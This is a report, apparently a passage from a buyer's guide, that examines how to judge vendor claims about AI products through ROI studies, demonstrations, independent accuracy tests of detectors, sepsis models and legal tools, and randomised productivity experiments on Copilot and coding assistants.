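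The nine-hour time saving is self-reported, taken from the interviews and survey. The 50% is Forrester's standard assumption and did not come from Copilot customers. The table below shows how the ROI changes when those two figures change and everything else stays the same.

| Change to the model | ROI over three years |
|---|---|
| No change | 116% |
| 75% of saved time becomes useful work | 171% |
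| 25% of saved time becomes useful work | 60% |
| Users save five hours a month | 67% |
| No extra sales | 29% |
| No extra sales, and 25% of saved time becomes useful work | −26% |

These alternatives are all plausible. The average in Microsoft's own survey was 14 minutes saved a day, or roughly five hours a month. Counting half of the saved time may also be too much or too little. When Microsoft asked people who saved more than 30 minutes a day how they spent that time, 53% named focused work, but the second most common answer, at 16%, was more meetings.

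The sales benefit is harder to check. By the third year the composite has 2.7% more promising sales leads, wins 20.5% of them instead of 20%, and keeps slightly more of its customers. Together they add $159 million in revenue, of which Forrester counts 7.8% as profit before its risk adjustment. A sales team's success rate can move by half a percentage point for many reasons, and only a comparison with similar teams that lacked Copilot could isolate the product's effect. Yet the assumed sales benefit is large enough that the model would show a small profit even if all the saved time were worth nothing.

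Elsewhere, Forrester was cautious. It adjusted benefits down and costs up, and it included staff time for training. Its cost figures may be the most useful part of the study for a buyer. A licence cost $30 per user per month, but the study's composite organisation spent about $91 once set-up, support and training were included. Forrester writes that it makes no assumptions about the returns other organisations will get, and it "strongly advises" readers to use their own estimates. Microsoft reviewed the study and gave feedback, but Forrester kept editorial control.

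Forrester's *Total Economic Impact of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) covers smaller businesses. It projects an ROI of 132% to 353% for an invented firm with 200 employees. Forrester interviewed 12 people at seven businesses and surveyed 266 decision-makers.

Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft’s Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) estimates a 120% return on investment for an invented company of 10,000, based on savings that are easier to verify. Over three years, the company leaves 158 vacant posts unfilled and spends less on software and outside services. A real customer could find these savings in its accounts, unlike saved minutes. Building the agents accounts for $15.1 million of the $20.2 million cost, and subscriptions and usage charges for only $2.5 million, so a buyer who compares vendors on subscription prices alone would miss most of the cost.

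Other vendors offer similar studies. Salesforce commissioned one from Forrester for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, and Futurum's *IBM watsonx Orchestrate* (2026) uses customer interviews and a composite to estimate the value of an IBM product. Forrester has also applied its method to its own marketing-content service and found an ROI of 104% over 18 months, based on seven interviews. Vendors have little reason to advertise studies with poor results, so the ones buyers see are probably skewed toward good results. Buyers can still copy a study's layout into a spreadsheet and replace the composite's hours, wages and sales with their own.

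### Demonstrations and test scores

A live demonstration shows that a product can do a task at least once. That was enough to support Microsoft's claims about summarising and drafting, but a demonstration can't show how often the product fails. Software that gets a task right four times in five will usually pass a demonstration of one task, and it will pass three in a row about half the time. It is even more likely to pass if the vendor has rehearsed with the same files. A buyer learns more by bringing several of the firm's own documents, including a messy one, and running each one more than once.

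Vendors can edit recorded demonstrations. When Google launched its Gemini model in December 2023, a video appeared to show the model responding immediately to speech and live images. The advertising lawyer Gonzalo Mon writes in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* that Google had actually used still images and typed prompts, and had shortened the answers and waiting times. The National Advertising Division was not satisfied with a brief caption about shortened sequences, and Google removed the video from search results.

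Test scores are better evidence of reliability because they cover many attempts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers that anyone can use to compare models. But a vendor may quote the score of the model it rents, which doesn't measure what the vendor has added. A model that does well on exam questions may also do poorly on a customer's invoices, and its training data may have included the test questions.

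The Division has looked at several accuracy claims since the Copilot case, though for household products. In December 2025 it decided a case about a baby monitor that Horizon Brands advertised as "AI-powered". According to the law firm Katten's summary, *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims*, the Division accepted that label because the monitor contained an AI chip. But in the company's internal tests, the monitor detected laughter with about 89% accuracy and crying with about 78%, and it worked only at certain distances with the baby in view. The Division recommended that the company disclose such limits. It also criticised the tests, which used small samples and had no documented method.

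Kami Vision, which sold a camera for detecting falls, claimed "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts". But a camera that is 99% accurate can still raise false alerts. If it checked for a fall once a minute and 1% of its checks were wrong, it would make about 14 mistakes a day. Mon (2026) explains in *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* that the National Advertising Division did not rule on the claim because the company had stopped marketing the product.

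Some vendors also test their products in ordinary use. *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that sells AI coding tools, describes testing cost-saving changes to the company's coding agent in controlled experiments before releasing them. Four changes each produced savings of between 2.3% and 5.5%. GitHub warns that the effects don't necessarily add together, so a salesperson who promised their sum, nearly 14%, might be overstating the savings.

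Few advertisements get the scrutiny that Copilot's did. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the non-profit organisation that runs the Division, reports that four of the 33 cases the Division closed that year after its own monitoring involved AI. The Division also asked Genspark to substantiate claims about its AI agents on its website and in the New York subway. It got no substantive response and announced in September 2026 that it would refer the company to the FTC, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Genspark to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Without a response, buyers have no evidence to check, though Genspark's claims may still be true.

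### Customer stories

Many customer stories contain little more than praise. Microsoft quotes the chief executive of Lumen Technologies as saying that staff were seeing "immediate productivity improvements with Copilot", but gives no figure. Other stories include details a buyer can follow up. A managing director at a media company told Forrester that for more than 80% of requests for proposals, AI agents had cut the response time from weeks to a day and improved the quality of the responses. A buyer could ask how many contracts the company won before and after it started using the agents.

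Vendors choose which customer stories to publish, so even a long list of them reveals little about the typical customer. If only 2% of a vendor's 2,000 customers are delighted, the vendor can still publish 40 true, glowing accounts.

A single story can still be strong evidence that something is possible. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The change added about a million lines of code. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Sumner as saying that Anthropic's coding tool had been running on the new version for nearly a month, that it started 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The AI use cost an estimated $165,000, which Sumner did not have to pay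 because he works for Anthropic.

Anthropic's interest in having people believe this account is a poor reason to dismiss it, because the company put the new version into one of its own products, where serious faults would embarrass it. The result shows that in 2026 a skilled engineer using AI could complete a very large rewrite that held up in daily use.

How much the AI saved is less certain, because nobody did the same job by hand. The $165,000 also leaves out salaries, so it can't be used as the total cost in an ROI calculation.

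Sumner had an automated test suite with a million checks, which could catch many of the AI's mistakes before they reached users. A firm that wants AI to answer customers' letters is unlikely to have anything comparable. Before relying on a story like this one, the firm should work out who would catch the wrong answers and what their time would cost.

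## Independent tests of advertised accuracy

A buyer who can't rely on a vendor's own figures can look for an external validation, a test by outsiders on data the vendor did not choose. Some of the best-documented tests cover detectors of AI-written text, hospital software and legal research tools. Several products fell far short of their advertised accuracy, but others matched it.

### The Workado detector

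Workado, an Arizona company once called Content at Scale AI, sold software to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It marketed the software mainly to marketers, students and other writers. On its website, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. Limited use was free, and a subscription cost $49 a month.

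According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado did not build or train the model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The students' page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, gives the model's accuracy on research abstracts as 98.2%, almost exactly what Workado advertised. On other kinds of text, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Abstracts are short and formal and follow a standard pattern, so a model trained on them may learn how ChatGPT writes abstracts but little about how it writes other text, such as advertisements. The students had also released detectors trained on Wikipedia introductions, or on a mixture of introductions and abstracts. Workado told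 customers that its detector had been trained on Wikipedia, but it used one trained only on abstracts.

The 53% figure is only the share of AI-written text that the model caught, although the FTC's press release called it the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". It doesn't show how often the model wrongly flagged human writing. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures both come from the students' test, and that test used equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts, because 74.5% is the average of 53.2% and 95.8%. The complaint's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will catch AI-written copy. It is harsh as a description of the model's overall accuracy, though 74.5% is still far below 98.3%.

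The students had published these results, so Workado could have found them without running a test. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC voted 3–0 for a final order that bars Workado from making claims about its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The order also requires the company to email eligible customers about the settlement.

### How many flags are right

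Suppose a publisher runs 1,000 documents through a detector, and AI wrote 100 of them. The detector's sensitivity is the share of the 100 AI-written documents that it flags. Its specificity is the share of the 900 human-written documents that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all 1,000 documents that are AI-written, here 10%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | AI documents flagged | Human documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
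|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 98 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 84% |
| 53% | 53% | 53 of 100 | 423 of 900 | 11% |
| 53% | 96% | 53 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 60% |

Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 documents, each by a different author, and 100 of them were written with AI. A detector that is right 98% of the time on both AI-written and human-written documents flags 116 of them, 98 correctly. The other 18 flagged authors wrote their own work. A publisher who reads "98% accurate" as "a flagged author is 98% likely to have used AI" would treat those 18 people unfairly.

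A hypothetical detector that is 53% accurate on both AI and human text would be right in only 53 of its 476 flags, or about 11%. The publisher would do almost as well by picking documents at random, since 10% of those would be AI-written. The detector in the last row is closer to what the students' results imply about Workado's model, which seems to have missed a lot of AI text but rarely flagged human text. Its overall accuracy on this mix of documents would be about 92%, because most of them are human-written and it gets nearly all of those right.

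The base rate can matter as much as the detector's quality. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 documents, the 98% detector would flag about 10 AI documents and 20 human ones, so two out of three flags would be wrong. If AI wrote 500, 98% of the flags would be right. The publisher has to estimate the base rate itself, though the vendor can supply the sensitivity and specificity.

### Newer detectors

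Today's commercial detectors are much better than the one Workado sold. Vendors claim that their detectors wrongly flag less than 1% of human writing (a specificity above 99%), according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the August 2026 paper that also gives Pangram's 99.98% figure. The paper reports tests of Pangram 3.2 and a rival, GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology.

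The 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 are the fairest test of that claim, because they predate tools like ChatGPT. Neither detector flagged any of them. With a sample of that size, the true error rate on such abstracts is probably no higher than about 1%, which fits the vendors' claims. The researchers also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts from the full articles. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of these, and GPTZero missed about 15%.

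The results are harder to interpret for text that a person wrote and an AI then edited. The test had Gemini reword the human abstracts to make the prose better and more human-sounding, which goes further than a grammar check. Pangram flagged 64% of the older edited abstracts and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the buyer wants to know. An AI did choose some of the words, but a company that lets its writers polish their work with AI can't use the flags to find people who broke its rules.

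When the researchers ran the texts through Undetectable AI, a product that rewrites text to get past detectors, both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI-written versions. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* points out that someone who openly uses AI to tidy a draft may be more likely to be flagged than someone who has AI write everything and then disguises it.

Pangram also flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts but only 2% of the chemistry abstracts. These may be false alarms, or theologians may use more AI, and the study's data can't show which. A claim of 99% specificity therefore applies to wholly human text and is little guide to how a detector handles edited or disguised text. The study didn't test marketing copy or business reports.

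### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that gives patients a score for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic's documents reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

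In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct.

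Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and that they had used a low threshold, suited to a team willing to accept more false alarms to catch more cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more sepsis, and it would not have changed the AUROC. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might have missed. These seem to be the patients the researchers meant when they wrote that the model caught "only 7%", since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Finding them would be valuable, but staff would have had to deal with alerts in nearly 7,000 hospital stays.

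The two sides had also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Hospitals, however, were buying the model to warn them of sepsis that nobody had yet noticed.

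Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). It released the model in August 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients.

Epic's updated sepsis model performed close to or above its advertised AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in independent testing. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. The result is more convincing because Wong and Singh, who both worked on this study, had also worked on the 2021 study that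 criticized the old model.

Most of the sepsis model's alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, largely because sepsis is uncommon. The MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but only 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUROC was 0.85. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, occurring in 1.8% of the visits analyzed, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

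The test may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. Staff were also already receiving the alerts, which may have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers counted as signs of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the sites started using the new model, so a large effect of this kind is less likely. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

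Epic sells other prediction models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's AUROC figures with the review's.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests combined |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
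| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model did almost exactly as well as Epic said, but the appointments model did much worse than Epic said. Epic produced both figures, so a hospital can't judge one Epic product by another's record. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and pointed to the 2026 test of the new sepsis model. That is a fair reply about sepsis, but it doesn't show the other models have improved.

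### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell databases of court decisions and statutes, and both have added AI assistants that answer legal questions. Chatbots sometimes "hallucinate", or make things up, and courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases. Both companies try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the assistant searches the database and a language model then answers from the documents found. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

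Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, put 202 questions to these products between March and May 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They registered the questions with an outside organisation beforehand so that they could not later choose the ones that made a product look bad. Some questions came from bar exams, some concerned recent changes in the law, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers read every answer and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

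Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Its Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4, used without a legal database, hallucinated more than any of the three. The vendors' method therefore reduced hallucinations, as they claimed, but they were wrong to suggest that it had eliminated them.

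LexisNexis's claim was also narrower than it sounded. The company promised that *linked citations* would be free of hallucinations, which could mean merely that the cited cases exist. In an early trial question, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion law, which comes from a ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The ruling is real, so a link to it would work, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would be wrong about the law. Such mistakes may be harder to spot than an invented case, because the lawyer has to read the ruling and know what happened to it later.

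Thomson Reuters had not given the researchers access to the Westlaw tool for the first version of the study, but did so soon after it came out, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024). Once tested, the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal products. This may be partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough to count against an answer. Longer answers also give lawyers more to check.

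These results apply to the products as they were in spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August, so the study covered neither.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a later test of legal AI, used 200 research questions and reference answers supplied by law firms. Vals collected the responses in July 2025, and lawyers and law librarians marked them without knowing who had written them. Three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, were 78% to 81% accurate when they gave an answer. ChatGPT scored 80%, and practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid sources.

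The difference between Stanford's 65% and Vals's 80% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different questions and marking rules. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters don't appear in the Vals results. Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published results can still be accurate for the remaining products, but their average may be higher than the market's. Vals also had a customer relationship with at least one of the participants.

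Alexi soon advertised its score of "80% accuracy, compared to a lawyer baseline of 71%". The claim is true, and it is better evidence than most vendors offer. The company also listed ways it had beaten ChatGPT, such as citing valid law and leaving fewer questions unanswered, but didn't mention that ChatGPT had matched its accuracy. A small law firm deciding whether to pay for a specialist tool would want to know that.

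### Radiology products

Antonissen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 AI products for reading medical scans, all certified for sale in Europe in 2023. They found at least one paper for 66% of the products. A count in 2020 had found papers for only 36 of 100 products.

This is a big improvement, though a third of the products were on sale with no such evidence. Fewer than half of the papers were independent of the vendor, and most measured how accurately the software read scans, not whether patients did better. The count treats papers with good and poor results the same, so a hospital still has to read them. It also leaves out papers published since early 2023.

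### Why an honest test can overstate

A vendor can test its product carefully, report the result truthfully and still publish a figure that few customers will match.

Including easy cases in a test raises a model's score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, in which Epic's first sepsis model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Predictions made late in a stay are easier because the records already contain the tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Patel and colleagues report the same study's result as 0.62, or 62%, after leaving out predictions made once patients already met the criteria for sepsis.

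Including many low-risk patients can also raise a model's measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of Epic's second sepsis model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits were by people whom emergency staff sent home, and very few of them had sepsis. Giving these patients low scores raises the AUROC, but doctors don't need help ruling out sepsis in someone with a sprained ankle. The AUROC also varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three widely used definitions, and a vendor could honestly report any of these figures.

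Customers also differ from the organisations in the vendor's test. Epic's first model scored from 0.54 to 0.72 across the 11 sites in Patel and colleagues' study. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Measured accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score at which a product raises an alert. A vendor that tries many thresholds on its test data and reports the best result will usually make its product look more accurate than it would be on new data. A threshold that works for one customer may also be wrong for another. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second model required a threshold of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Using Emory's threshold in Michigan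 would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

Finally, the tested version may not be the one the customer uses. In August 2025, 95 health organisations were using Epic's second sepsis model, but more than 100 still had the first. A manager at a hospital with the first model could read the second model's good results from 2026 and believe they applied to the hospital's own alerts. A buyer of legal tools might make the opposite mistake and reject a current product because of its predecessor's errors in 2024. Online software can change without the customer installing anything, so a buyer should ask which version produced the advertised figure, when the test took place, and what the vendor has changed since.

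## Randomised experiments on speed and productivity

Comparing people who have a product with people who don't can give a misleading figure for the time it saves. Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant to the 50 employees who ask for it, and they finish their reports 29% faster than the 50 who didn't ask. The volunteers may already have been faster, or may have had easier reports that month. Comparing the volunteers' speed before and after they got the assistant can also mislead, because work can speed up for other reasons, such as the end of a busy season.

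In a randomised experiment, participants are chosen by chance to get the product or go without it. If the groups are large, they will be much alike in skill, motivation and workload, including in ways nobody thought to measure. A difference in speed too big to be luck must then come from having the product. The result applies only to the people, tasks and product version in the experiment. Participants also usually know which group they are in, which may affect how hard they try.

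### Microsoft's experiment on 365 Copilot

Microsoft's "29% faster" figure came from a few set tasks, but the company has also tested Copilot in ordinary office work. When Copilot was new, a large firm could buy only 300 licences, so a lottery was an easy way to share them out. Microsoft's marketing team recruited firms that agreed to randomly assign at least 50 licences among a pool of at least twice as many workers, and to keep those assignments for six months. Workers who got a licence could use Copilot as much or as little as they liked.

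*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, January 2025) gave a first analysis of more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, May 2025) gave a fuller one, covering 7,137 workers at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft. They used software logs, which record when someone opens an email, joins a meeting or edits a document, so the results don't depend on workers' own estimates of time saved.

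Many licences went unused for weeks at a time. In the January analysis, an average of 38% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week, ranging from 9% to 75% across firms. At $30 a month per licence, the monthly cost per weekly user was $40 at the firm with the highest use and $333 at the firm with the lowest. In the May analysis, use peaked at 55% in the first weeks and later settled at about 37%. One in ten workers never tried the product. A worker's firm predicted use better than industry or earlier work habits did. The researchers suspect that training and management explain part of this, but they had no data on either.

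Because use was low, the experiment has two results for every outcome. The effect of a licence is the average over everyone who received one, including people who ignored it. To get the effect on users, the researchers essentially divide that average by the extra share of people who used Copilot because they had a licence. In January, licence holders spent 12 fewer minutes a week reading email, and dividing by about 39% gives 31 minutes for users. A firm that pays for every licence needs the smaller number, though a vendor will naturally prefer to advertise the larger one.

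The table shows the main results from May. "Regular users" used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and "n.s." (not significant) marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Average before | Effect of a licence | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
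| Time in Word, hours a week | 1.6 | +0.1 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| Hours from starting to finishing a document | 187 | −5 (n.s.) | −10 (n.s.) |
| The same, for documents with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Documents finished a week | 0.76 | +0.03 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |

A licence saved 12 minutes of email a week in the January analysis and 1.3 hours in the May one, mostly because the researchers had changed what they counted. In January they counted only the time a worker had an email open, an average of 2.8 hours a week. In May they counted "sessions", which continue until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening another email. A session includes time spent writing replies and anything else the worker does between emails. Someone who glances at the inbox every ten minutes all morning has a three-hour session, and could make it much shorter by checking less often, without handling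 any email faster. The true saving from a licence probably lies between the two figures.

Another reason the 3.6 hours for regular users may be too high is that the calculation attributes the whole saving to them, and occasional users may have saved time too. Still, the drop in email time is good evidence that Copilot changed how people worked. It appeared in the first month and lasted through the experiment. Licence holders also replied to about as many conversations as everyone else, so they weren't just neglecting their inboxes.

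In January, the researchers reported that users completed documents 12% faster. In May, they improved the analysis by including only regular Word users and allowing more strictly for chance findings, and the overall effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Only documents with several authors showed a clear improvement. Completion time is calendar time from the first edit until 90% of the edits are done, so a report left untouched over a weekend takes two days longer.

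Workers used Copilot most in Teams, where it summarises meetings, but on average they spent no less time in meetings. The effect in January varied widely between firms. Licence holders spent 26 minutes more a week in meetings at six firms, and 25 minutes less at a similar number. A good summary might let someone skip a meeting, or it might encourage a team to hold more of them. One person also can't easily shorten a meeting, and the typical licence holder had only one close colleague with Copilot. The effect could be larger at a firm that gives everyone the product, but this experiment can't show whether it would be.

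The biggest gap in the logs is that they don't measure the quality of the work. To protect privacy, the researchers saw nothing that workers wrote. A report finished three days early counts as an improvement even if it contains an invented figure, and an email counts as handled even if Copilot's summary left out the deadline. Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of "concentration time", which the researchers define as any block of at least half an hour in the working day without email, so an hour in a meeting counts. The comparison group was free to use ChatGPT and similar tools, so the experiment measured what Copilot added to those tools.

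### Coding assistants from 2022 to 2025

Experiments on AI tools for programmers have found effects ranging from large time savings to time lost. The best-known early result comes from Sida Peng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. They asked developers to write a simple web server in the programming language JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time. The test was fair, but the task was unusually favourable to the AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that most programming isn't like this task, and that the model had probably seen many similar servers in its training data.

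Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, again including Microsoft staff, then tested GitHub Copilot on 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gain went mainly to junior staff, and that senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

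These experiments counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they are merged into the main code. An earlier analysis of two of the companies estimated the increase at 12.9–21.8% for Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% for Accenture. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists that analysis among those that found no significant change, which suggests that even thousands of developers may be too few to measure a moderate gain precisely. Counting pull requests can also mislead, because a developer who splits one change into two appears twice as productive.

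### Slower work that felt faster

Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, avoided the counting problem by defining the tasks in advance. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

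The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers outside the study also expected AI to save time, by 39% and 38% respectively.

A survey of these 16 people would have found that AI made them faster, and a vendor could have advertised the result in good faith. Many advertised savings are self-reported, so the experiment is relevant far beyond programming. In a post about its communications, METR (2025) considers "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". But a study of 16 developers can't show how large the error is in other jobs. People who write routine letters, for instance, may judge their time better because each letter resembles the last.

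The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. The true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, and more than half of the developers had never used Cursor before. The choice of jobs may also have hidden some of AI's benefits. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalled holding back jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also warned that people still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

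METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and by 4% for the 47 new participants. Either result could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

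METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some turned down the study, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it has only weak evidence of how much.

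The more useful people find a product, the harder it is to recruit a comparison group, which makes it difficult to get better evidence about popular products.

### Task, experience and version

Differences between the tasks can explain most of the gap between a 56% time saving and a 19% loss. Peng's developers wrote a small program from scratch, with a clear specification and automatic tests to check whether it worked. METR's developers changed projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict, partly unwritten standards. They had far more knowledge of these projects than any model had access to, so they had less to learn from an assistant and more of its output to correct. A buyer whose staff do short, standard tasks in areas they don't know well should expect a result closer to Peng's.

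The products also changed, from the GitHub Copilot of 2022, which only suggested code, to the agents many developers were using by late 2025. METR's two experiments suggest that newer tools helped, at least for the ten developers who took part in both, but those developers' tasks and pay changed too. Nobody has randomly assigned the same people to the tools of 2022 and 2026, so how much of the improvement comes from the models is partly guesswork.

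All these experiments tested products older than the strongest models of 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than expected, but the engineers had chosen to use the agents. A US export control order created something closer to random assignment. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the order cut off access to the model for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on the older Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these users and compared them with 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5.

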